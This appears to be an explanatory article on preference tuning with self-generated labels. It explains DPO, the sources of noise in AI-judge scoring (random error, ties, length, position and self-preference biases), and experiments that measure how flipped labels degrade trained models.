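# Noise in self-generated preference labels, and how choosing the best and worst responses reduces it

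## How a model labels its own training pairs

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. One part of post-training is preference tuning, in which developers take two responses to the same request, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write the better one and less likely to write the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists preference tuning alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, preference tuning is mostly about style and subtle qualities people like but can't easily measure, and its data are noisier than instruction-tuning data.

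Preference labels originally came from people, who are slow and expensive, so developers now often use software instead. The model writes several responses, an automatic evaluator scores each one, and the scores determine which response is labeled as better. Sometimes the evaluator is the model being trained. These labels are cheap, but some identify the worse response as the better one. Researchers call these errors label noise. A simple way to reduce it is to sample several responses and train only on the highest-scored and lowest-scored ones.

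### One request, two responses

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the model's training data. The model answered the request "What are some tips for taking better photos with my smartphone?" several times, and two of the answers became a training pair, one labelled the winner and the other the loser. A reasonable person could prefer either. Both are numbered lists of the same eight tips: clean the lens, find good light, tap to focus, use gridlines, get close, try burst mode, vary the angle and edit afterwards. The winning list names three editing apps and ends by encouraging the reader to practise. Only the losing list suggests a lamp for indoor shots, and it uses the phrase "don't be afraid" twice.

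The request and the two lists together make up a preference pair. The request (the prompt) is usually written $x$, the chosen response $y_w$, for "winning", and the rejected one $y_l$, for "losing". The pair records which list was chosen, but not how much better it is than the other.

### From pairs to a training signal

To learn from an order, one needs some assumption about how orders come about. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

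$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. When two rewards are close, the choice between the responses is nearly random. A labeller who behaves exactly as the model assumes still picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the difference is 1.

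The older way to train on labeled pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both stages, and most work on self-made pairs relies on it.

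The derivation is short. The reinforcement learning stage maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference tuning. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ permits more drift. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the ideal model is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward high reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

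$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a nuisance, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but probabilities the language model can already supply. To write it down, let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the number of times likelier it makes response $y$ than the reference model does. The loss for a single pair is

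$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\Big)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

In the photo tips example, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model at the first step, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that some steps later the model's probability is ten times the reference model's for the chosen list and a tenth of the reference model's for the rejected list. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the quantity in the large brackets is 0.46. Its sigmoid is 0.61, and the loss has fallen to 0.49.

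Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that depends on how the model currently ranks the two. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.39 once the model has moved as far as in the example. It approaches 1 when the model ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$ by a wide margin, so training pushes hardest on the pairs whose labels the model contradicts. The loss doesn't include the scores behind a label, so DPO treats a pair the same way whether the evaluator scored the two responses a third of a point apart or four points apart.

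### Where the scores come from

Developers have three main ways of scoring a response without a person.

**A prompted judge** is an ordinary language model that receives the request, the response and a list of criteria, and writes a score, usually after a few lines of justification. In a variant, it sees two responses and names the better one. The judge can be a separate, stronger model or the one in training. It generates its score as text, usually with random sampling, so the same response can get a 4 on one scoring and a 5 on the next.

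**A reward model** is the specialised scorer from the two-stage route above. Developers typically take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on existing preference pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model. Training requires labelled pairs, but scoring then takes little compute, and the same response gets the same number each time. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers used an in-house reward model to score sampled responses to writing prompts, then assembled preference pairs from the results.

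**The implicit reward** comes as a by-product of DPO. Once DPO training is over, the log-ratio inside its loss is itself a usable score:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$$

As before, $\rho(y)$ is the number of times likelier the trained model makes the response than the reference model does, so a response scores high if preference tuning has made it much more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely scores 0.23, and one whose probability hasn't changed scores 0. The formula omits $Z(x)$, so scores can't be compared across prompts, but they can be compared between responses to the same prompt, which is enough to label a pair.

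Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used a model's implicit reward to label its own responses. They took models that had already been through one round of DPO on outside preference data and sampled several new responses per prompt. They scored each response by its implicit reward, which compares the current model's probabilities with its predecessor's, then ran DPO again on the highest-scored against the lowest-scored. They used no judge or separate reward model. Their full method also penalises length. It mixes some of the original preference data back in, partly because they expected the implicit reward to get some labels wrong. The full method raised the length-corrected scores of two base models by 8.02 and 9.35 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those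 of GPT-4 Turbo.

### Self-rewarding training, step by step

The photo tips came from the best-known pipeline in which a model labels its own pairs. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained a response, a short justification and a score out of 5. The researchers included only examples whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had. The resulting model, M1, could both answer requests and grade answers.

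The loop began with a separate, fixed model writing new prompts, including the smartphone question, in the style of the human ones. M1 wrote four responses to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. M1 then graded its own responses from 0 to 5, using a prompt that awards one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised in the voice of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. Because the scores varied from one grading to the next, the researchers had M1 score every response three times and took the average.

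Yuan and colleagues don't print the scores for the photo tips, but invented ones show how the step works:

| Response | First scoring | Second scoring | Third scoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |

A has the highest average and C the lowest, so A becomes the chosen response and C the rejected one. The pipeline leaves out B and D. D would have been the chosen response if the pipeline had used only the first scoring, and the rejected one if it had used only the third.

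If the highest and lowest averages were equal, the researchers threw the prompt away. Ties can eliminate a lot of data. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the judging examples, the model often failed to produce a score in the right format or gave nearly everything a 4, and two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. With the judging examples, M1 produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts. DPO on those pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and graded responses to about 15,000 new prompts, which gave 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those produced M3.

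On AlpacaEval 2, M1 won 9.94% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, M2 won 15.38% and M3 won 20.44%. A further round reached 22.97%, a gain about half the size of the previous two, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. They also tried dropping the rejected responses and fine-tuning on 11,254 responses that had scored a perfect 5. This didn't help, as the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the fine-tuned baseline and lost 30%. The training signal seems to have come from the contrast between better and worse responses.

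Yuan and colleagues say that longer responses may account for part of the gain in these win rates. The average response grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3, and the plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate doesn't correct for length, which automatic evaluators tend to favour. But the later models also did better in a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, in which three members of the team voted on each pair. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, even though the model's judgments used for training disagreed with human rankings on roughly one pair in five.

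Llama 2 is long obsolete, and the experiment now matters mainly as the starting point for later work. Developers in 2025 and 2026 use much the same method at larger scale, often with a stronger outside judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating four responses per prompt, scoring them with a separate model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, for about 150,000 pairs per model. *Olmo 3* (2025) also uses the worst response as the rejected one in its judge-labelled pairs, and combines these with pairs that match a large model's response with a small model's. Self-judging has also spread to reinforcement learning. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its own answers to open-ended requests, and in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compares its own successful attempts at a task.

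When a judge, a reward model or an implicit reward labels a pair, the score alone determines which response counts as better. DPO trains on that order without checking it. If the two lists of photo tips had been graded the other way, the same training step would have pushed the model just as firmly toward the other list. When the scores rank the worse response higher, DPO therefore trains the model to prefer it.

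## Where the errors come from and how common they are

An evaluator can put two responses in the wrong order because of random error or systematic error. Random error changes from one scoring to the next, so scoring the responses again may reverse the order. Systematic error recurs every time, because some feature of a response, such as its length, raises its score without making it better. Some remedies for label noise reduce only random error, so it matters which kind caused a wrong label.

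One can write the score that a response $y$ gets on its $j$-th scoring as a sum:

$$s_j(y)=q(y)+b(y)+e_j(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the true quality of the response, $b(y)$ is the systematic error, and $e_j(y)$ is the random error, which is zero on average. Averaging many scores of the same response shrinks the random error toward zero but leaves $b(y)$ unchanged. A label depends only on the difference between two scores, so the systematic error cancels when it is the same for both responses.

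Suppose one response is truly 0.36 points better than another on a 10-point scale, and the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the judge scores each response once, it gets the order wrong 34% of the time. If it scores each nine times and averages the scores, that falls to 10%. Now suppose the judge also gives the worse response an extra half point for being longer. A single scoring then gets the order wrong 57% of the time, and the average of nine gets it wrong 69% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error but not the length bias.

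### Random error

The half-point bonus is invented, but the other two numbers are realistic. They come from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which measured random error by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task.

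That average hides a lot of variation. On 14 of the tasks the judges hardly wavered, with 2.9% of verdicts out of line. On the other 15 the figure was 23.6%, and for one judge on one reasoning task it was 56%. (A tie counted as a third possible verdict, which is how the figure can exceed half.)

Some of these reversals may come from position bias, since Yagubyan shuffled which response came first. But the scores also varied when the judges saw one response at a time. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10, while the average gap between the two competing responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Because the gaps are smaller than this variation, a single score for each response is weak evidence of which is better.

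This study was small, used two dated judges, and deliberately compared responses that were close in quality. But pairs in self-rewarding training also tend to be close, because one model writes both responses. Haldar and Hockenmaier found similar instability in open models in *Rating Roulette* (2025). On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations, their most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

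Setting a judge's temperature to 0 turns off the random sampling in its output. When Yagubyan did this, the share of out-of-line verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The remaining variation probably comes from how the provider's servers batch and round calculations. However, a judge that makes a mistake at temperature 0 will usually repeat it, so rescoring won't reveal the mistake. Rescoring can't reveal a reward model's errors either, because the model always gives the same response the same score. This applies to errors specific to one response as well as to a general bias toward some style. A different scorer may not make the same response-specific errors.

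### Ties

Coarse scales add another problem, because a judge that scores from 0 to 5 may use only two or three of the six possible scores. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many of their judging examples had a score of 4, and they discarded some of these so that the model wouldn't learn to give everything a 4.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding method on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with four responses per prompt. Their appendix gives 5,000 prompts per round, which produced 3,696 usable pairs in the first round, 3,588 in the second and 3,646 in the third. The instruction-tuned version of the model produced 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168. On these figures, about 26% of prompts yielded no usable pair in Mistral-7B's first round, and 38% in the instruction-tuned version's.

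However, the main text of the same paper gives 4,000 prompts per round, which would reduce those losses to 8% and 23%. The smaller number may well be right, because the runs with finely graded scores, where ties are rare, used exactly 4,000 pairs per round.

Even the lower figures imply a great many ties. The pipeline loses a prompt only when all four responses have the same score. Ties between two or three of the four must be far more common, and they don't show up in the pair counts. When two responses share the top score, the pipeline still produces a pair but has to pick the chosen response arbitrarily.

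Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, counted ties of this kind. They had three judges score the same 15,406 responses, about four per prompt, on several scales:

| Scoring scale | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% |

A scale of 0 to 100 helps less than one might expect because the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values, mostly multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, two or three times as many as a 5-point scale provides.

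Stronger judges also often give different responses the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

A judge can sometimes tell two responses apart even when it gives them the same score. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg also asked GPT-5 directly which response was better, and ties dropped from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference ratings differed, the direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly found that single scores did worse than averaged ones mainly because they tied more often, and were about as accurate where they didn't tie.

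### Length

The best-known systematic error is a bias toward long responses. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average response grew by 42% from M1 to M2, reaching 1,552 characters, and by another 64% from M2 to M3. This growth alone doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since longer answers can be better.

In the Mistral experiment, most of the instruction-tuned model's apparent improvement seems to have come from writing longer responses. Over three rounds of self-rewarding training, its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-corrected win rate that Zhou and colleagues also report rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round but ended at 24.0%.

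Reward models also favor longer responses, possibly because of their training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Its review of past work finds that reward models still respond to length independently of content.

Recent measurements disagree about how much prompted judges favour longer responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the leading models of the time. The difference in length between responses had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where human annotators saw a tie and the judge didn't.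 The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured long responses much more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did.

The *PRIMEAPE* result is probably the better guide for self-made pairs, because it isolates responses that people find equally good, and many pairs from a single model are like that. The near-zero correlations are also a little odd. People often prefer longer answers, so a judge that agrees with people should show some correlation with length even if it has no length bias. Norman and colleagues used a single judging prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

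### Position

Position bias arises only when a judge sees two responses side by side. Gondara and colleagues tested for it by asking judges to compare a response with itself, which should produce a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise strongly favored the copy in the first position. When the two responses were different, DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favored the one in the second position.

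Position bias also shows that repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased by position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each slot half the time. Qwen 3 8B split its verdicts about 69 to 31 between the two slots, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's split was almost exactly even. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability statistics miss errors like this because they can't distinguish an error that the judge repeats on a response from a property of the response.

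Position bias is easy to treat. If developers shuffle the order of the responses, the bias no longer favours any particular response and becomes random error. If they have the model judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, much of the bias cancels out. Neither method corrects length bias, because the longer response is longer in either position.

### A judge's liking for its own writing

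Many studies have found that judges favour their own responses over those of other models, but a good model's responses may really be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for this by using only pairs of responses that two outside judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often each of 20 models picked its own response, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that other models had written. More capable models were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased.

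Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical that judges favour their own responses. They took cases where the judge's own response was the worse of the two and replaced it with an equally bad response from another model. The judges often voted for the replacement too, which suggests that they were unsure rather than biased towards themselves. On average, this explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some judges still showed a real bias. On AlpacaEval questions, Gemma 2 9B was 22.9 percentage points more likely to vote for its own inferior response than for another model's.

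Being told who wrote a response can also change a judge's score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when judges had no information about authorship. Labelling an item as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for self-rewarding training, because the judge wrote both responses and any fixed bonus for its own work cancels out. A preference for familiar text might not cancel out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If a judge gives higher scores to text it rates as more probable, the more conventional of its two responses has an advantage whether or not it's better. The size of that advantage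 is unclear because the experiments above compare a judge's writing with other models' writing.

### How often judges get the order right

Yuan and colleagues tested their judge on Open Assistant prompts, each with about three human-written answers that people had ranked. Before the model was trained on judging examples, its ranking matched the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs. After that training, agreement was 78.7% (M1). It rose to 80.4% (M2) and 81.7% (M3) over the next two rounds, although they added no new judging examples.

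The judge may have made more errors on the pairs it labelled in training than these figures suggest. Different people wrote the test answers, so those answers probably varied more in quality than four responses from one model.

Accuracy depended heavily on the judging prompt. With the same untrained model, a prompt that had the judge add up points gave 65.1% accuracy, while one that described five levels of quality and asked it to choose one gave 26.6%. Random guessing would get 50%. Ties may have counted as mistakes, which would explain part of the drop, but the rank correlation with the human order was also negative, at −0.18, so averaging more scores wouldn't have helped.

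Small models can be much worse judges than Llama 2 70B. Zhou and colleagues tested their self-rewarding Mistral models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of responses in which the better one is known. When ties are left out, the basic model picked the better response about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the instruction-tuned one about 60%.

Those are all old models. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested in spring 2026 did considerably better on some benchmarks:

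| Benchmark | What makes a response better | Weakest judge | Strongest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human experts preferred it | 78.8% (GPT-5.4-mini) | 85.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| JudgeBench | It is objectively correct | 64.5% (Qwen 3 8B) | 96.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| RewardBench | The benchmark marks it as chosen | 82.9% (Qwen 3 8B) | 95.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The best judges now rarely pick the wrong response when a question has a correct answer. Strong and weak judges score within a few points of each other at predicting human preferences. This probably reflects disagreement among people more than similar ability among judges, since human raters on MT-Bench agree with one another only about 81% of the time.

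However, high benchmark scores don't guarantee good labels on close pairs. Landesberg's main test is closer to the self-rewarding case because three of the four responses to each prompt came from the same Llama model, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama. When GPT-5 gave two responses different scores, it ranked them correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers that to 55.2%. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising that some prompts get better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

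### Some pairs are likelier to go wrong than others

A judge's flip rate, say 20%, is an average, and some pairs are more likely to be mislabeled than others. When Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare responses it had scored as tied, it was right 66.3% of the time when the responses were close in quality and 94.1% of the time when they were far apart. Consistency also varies by subject. Yagubyan's judges were steady on factual questions and role-play, but much less so on coding, writing and reasoning.

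Many methods for training on noisy preferences ignore this and assume one flip rate for all pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a model in which the rate depends on the pair. They imagine labelling as two stages. A labeller first forms a true preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something outside that preference, such as distraction, may reverse the recorded label. Let $p$ be the probability that the true preference favours the response marked as chosen, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a reversal. The probability of seeing the recorded label is then

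$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 0.82. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, it gives 0.58 and the label carries little information, and if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the label carries none.

A fixed-rate model uses the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Xu and colleagues instead estimate it for each pair with logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon(x,y_w,y_l)=\sigma\big(\omega\cdot h(x,y_w,y_l)+\omega_0\big)$$

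The features $h$ cover the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model in training, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, $h$ includes the average of the two values and the size of their difference. Training sets the weights $\omega$ and the constant $\omega_0$, which can capture, for instance, that labels are less reliable when both responses are long.

This is more realistic than a single rate, but it makes some strong assumptions, including that the features capture whatever makes a label unreliable. The theory is also somewhat circular. Xu and colleagues prove that training on noisy labels leads to the same model as training on clean ones if the flip probabilities are right, and that the method finds the right flip probabilities if the model's preferences are already right. In practice, neither is known at the start, so the method trains the language model briefly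 and then alternates between updating the flip probabilities and updating the model.

Applying the model to judges raises a further problem, because Xu and colleagues designed it for human labellers. Its features include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so it estimates the same chance of a flip whether the better response is the longer or the shorter one. That suits a labeller who gets confused by certain pairs, but the model can't represent a judge biased towards longer responses, which errs mostly when the shorter response is better.

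## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Because DPO pushes hardest on pairs whose labels the model contradicts, a wrong label has the most force on a pair that the model already had right. To see how much, let $d=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the difference in implicit reward between the response labelled chosen and the one labelled rejected. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

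$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-d)$ is the weight, which sets the size of the push.

Suppose the model already gives the better response an implicit reward 2.2 higher than the worse one. If the label is right, $d$ is 2.2 and the weight is 0.10, since the model has little left to learn. If the label is wrong, $d$ is −2.2 and the weight is 0.90, so the wrong label pushes the model about nine times as hard as the right one would. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting risky because a model's disagreement with a label may be a sign that the label is wrong.

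### The effect of a known flip rate

One wrong label among many right ones may not matter much, so the next step is to work out what happens on average. Take a large number of similar pairs, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have the wrong label, and let $d$ now be the difference in favour of the truly better response. The expected loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

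Its slope is $-(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-d)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(d)$. The first term comes from the right labels, which push $d$ up, and the second from the wrong ones, which push it down. They balance when $\sigma(d)=1-\varepsilon$, or

$$d=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Flip rate | Reward difference with the lowest expected loss | Push at the start of training, relative to clean labels |
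|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 100% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

When the labels are clean, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so it puts no limit on how certain the model becomes. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the loss is lowest when the model prefers the better response with 90% probability, which is the accuracy of the labels.

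The last column matters more in a short training run. At the first step $d$ is zero, so right and wrong labels have the same weight and partly cancel out, leaving $1-2\varepsilon$ of the push that clean labels would give. In the photo tips example, the difference had reached only 0.46. This is well below the limit for a 20% flip rate, so in a brief run with that much noise the model would mostly learn more slowly. At a 40% flip rate, the same difference would already be past the limit.

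This calculation assumes that one response is indisputably better. When people would disagree, let $p$ be the probability that they prefer the first response. Liang and colleagues prove that the optimum under noise is $\tilde p$, the probability in Xu and colleagues' model that the recorded label favors the first response. If $p$ is 0.9 and the flip rate is 20%, the trained model learns 0.74. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the learned probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as $p$, so on this account noise weakens the model's preferences but never reverses them.

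That is too optimistic when some kinds of pairs have a much higher flip rate than others. Suppose a judge favours long responses. It mislabels 70% of the pairs in which the better response is much shorter, which make up a sixth of the data, and 10% of the rest. The overall flip rate is only 20%, but the formula gives −0.85 for the first group, so the model learns to prefer the worse response in those pairs. A model that gave 0.68 points of implicit reward for being better and 1.52 for being longer would fit both groups exactly. More data labelled in the same way would only bring the trained model closer to that fit.

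The averages also depend on the model being unable to learn each pair's label separately. A preference dataset usually has one label per pair, and a large model can memorise many of them. Once the model can distinguish a mislabelled pair from similar pairs, their correct labels no longer counteract the wrong one. The loss on the mislabelled pair keeps falling as the model prefers the worse response more strongly, and the pair's weight is largest while the model still prefers the better one. Fitting such a pair may then affect the model's answers to other requests.

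### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers usually measure the damage by reversing a random share of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did so on two tasks with three kinds of simulated noise. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. The kind of noise made little difference. The trained model won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%.

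Performance falls slowly at first as the share of wrong labels grows, which suggests that preference datasets contain more signal than training needs. When 50% of the labels are wrong, they push the model in no particular direction on average, but each label still changes the model, and these random changes evidently make it worse.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines how training on noisy labels generalizes to new cases.

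Liang and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both now old. For the two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca, they had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with those of an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For the third, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the chosen ones in the dataset. The win rates for DPO were as follows:

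| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Flipping 40% of the labels reduced performance by 4 to 8 points on the chat datasets but by 13 and 22 points on the summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to flipped labels because it is more objective. A newer experiment in *TUR-DPO* (2026) fits that idea. The win rate of ordinary DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 58.7% with the original labels to 56.2% with 10% flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%.

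The choice of opponent also affects how large the damage looks. A model that beats a weak opponent nine times in ten can get noticeably worse and still win most of the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stronger opponent, the same small Qwen model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels. An equally good model would win 50% of comparisons. At three increasing rates of flipped labels, the model trained with DPO won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%.

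These experiments provide some evidence of memorising, but it is mixed. On the summaries with 20% of labels flipped, Liang and colleagues' Mistral model won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. Llama-2's win rate fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With the original labels, a second pass raised Llama-2's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. Liang and colleagues also found that the losses on wrongly and rightly labelled pairs grew more alike during training, as one would expect if the model were learning the wrong labels one by one.

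The small Qwen model, however, improved with a second pass at every flip rate. At the highest flip rate, the second pass raised the win rate from 26.4% to 34.5%, compared with a rise from 37.8% to 50.0% on the original labels. That model was trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and this may have limited how much it could memorise. One pass may also have been too little training.

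None of these experiments starts from perfect labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with no added noise. Some of those disagreements are surely the reward model's own errors. But if a fifth of the original labels were wrong, the "clean" baseline would already have lost part of its signal. Flipping 40% of the labels at random would then raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to 44%, rather than to 60%, because some of the flips would correct existing mistakes.

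Random flips also differ from a judge's errors in two ways. A judge errs most often on close pairs, where choosing the worse response does little harm, while random flipping reverses obvious pairs just as often, so the experiments could overstate the harm. They could also understate it, because a judge's errors can consistently favor one trait, such as length, and then they add up instead of canceling out as random flips would. Xu and colleagues try to get closer to real errors by reversing the pairs most likely to flip under a simulated noise model, but these flips can't reproduce a judge's bias toward longer responses.

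### How errors build up over rounds

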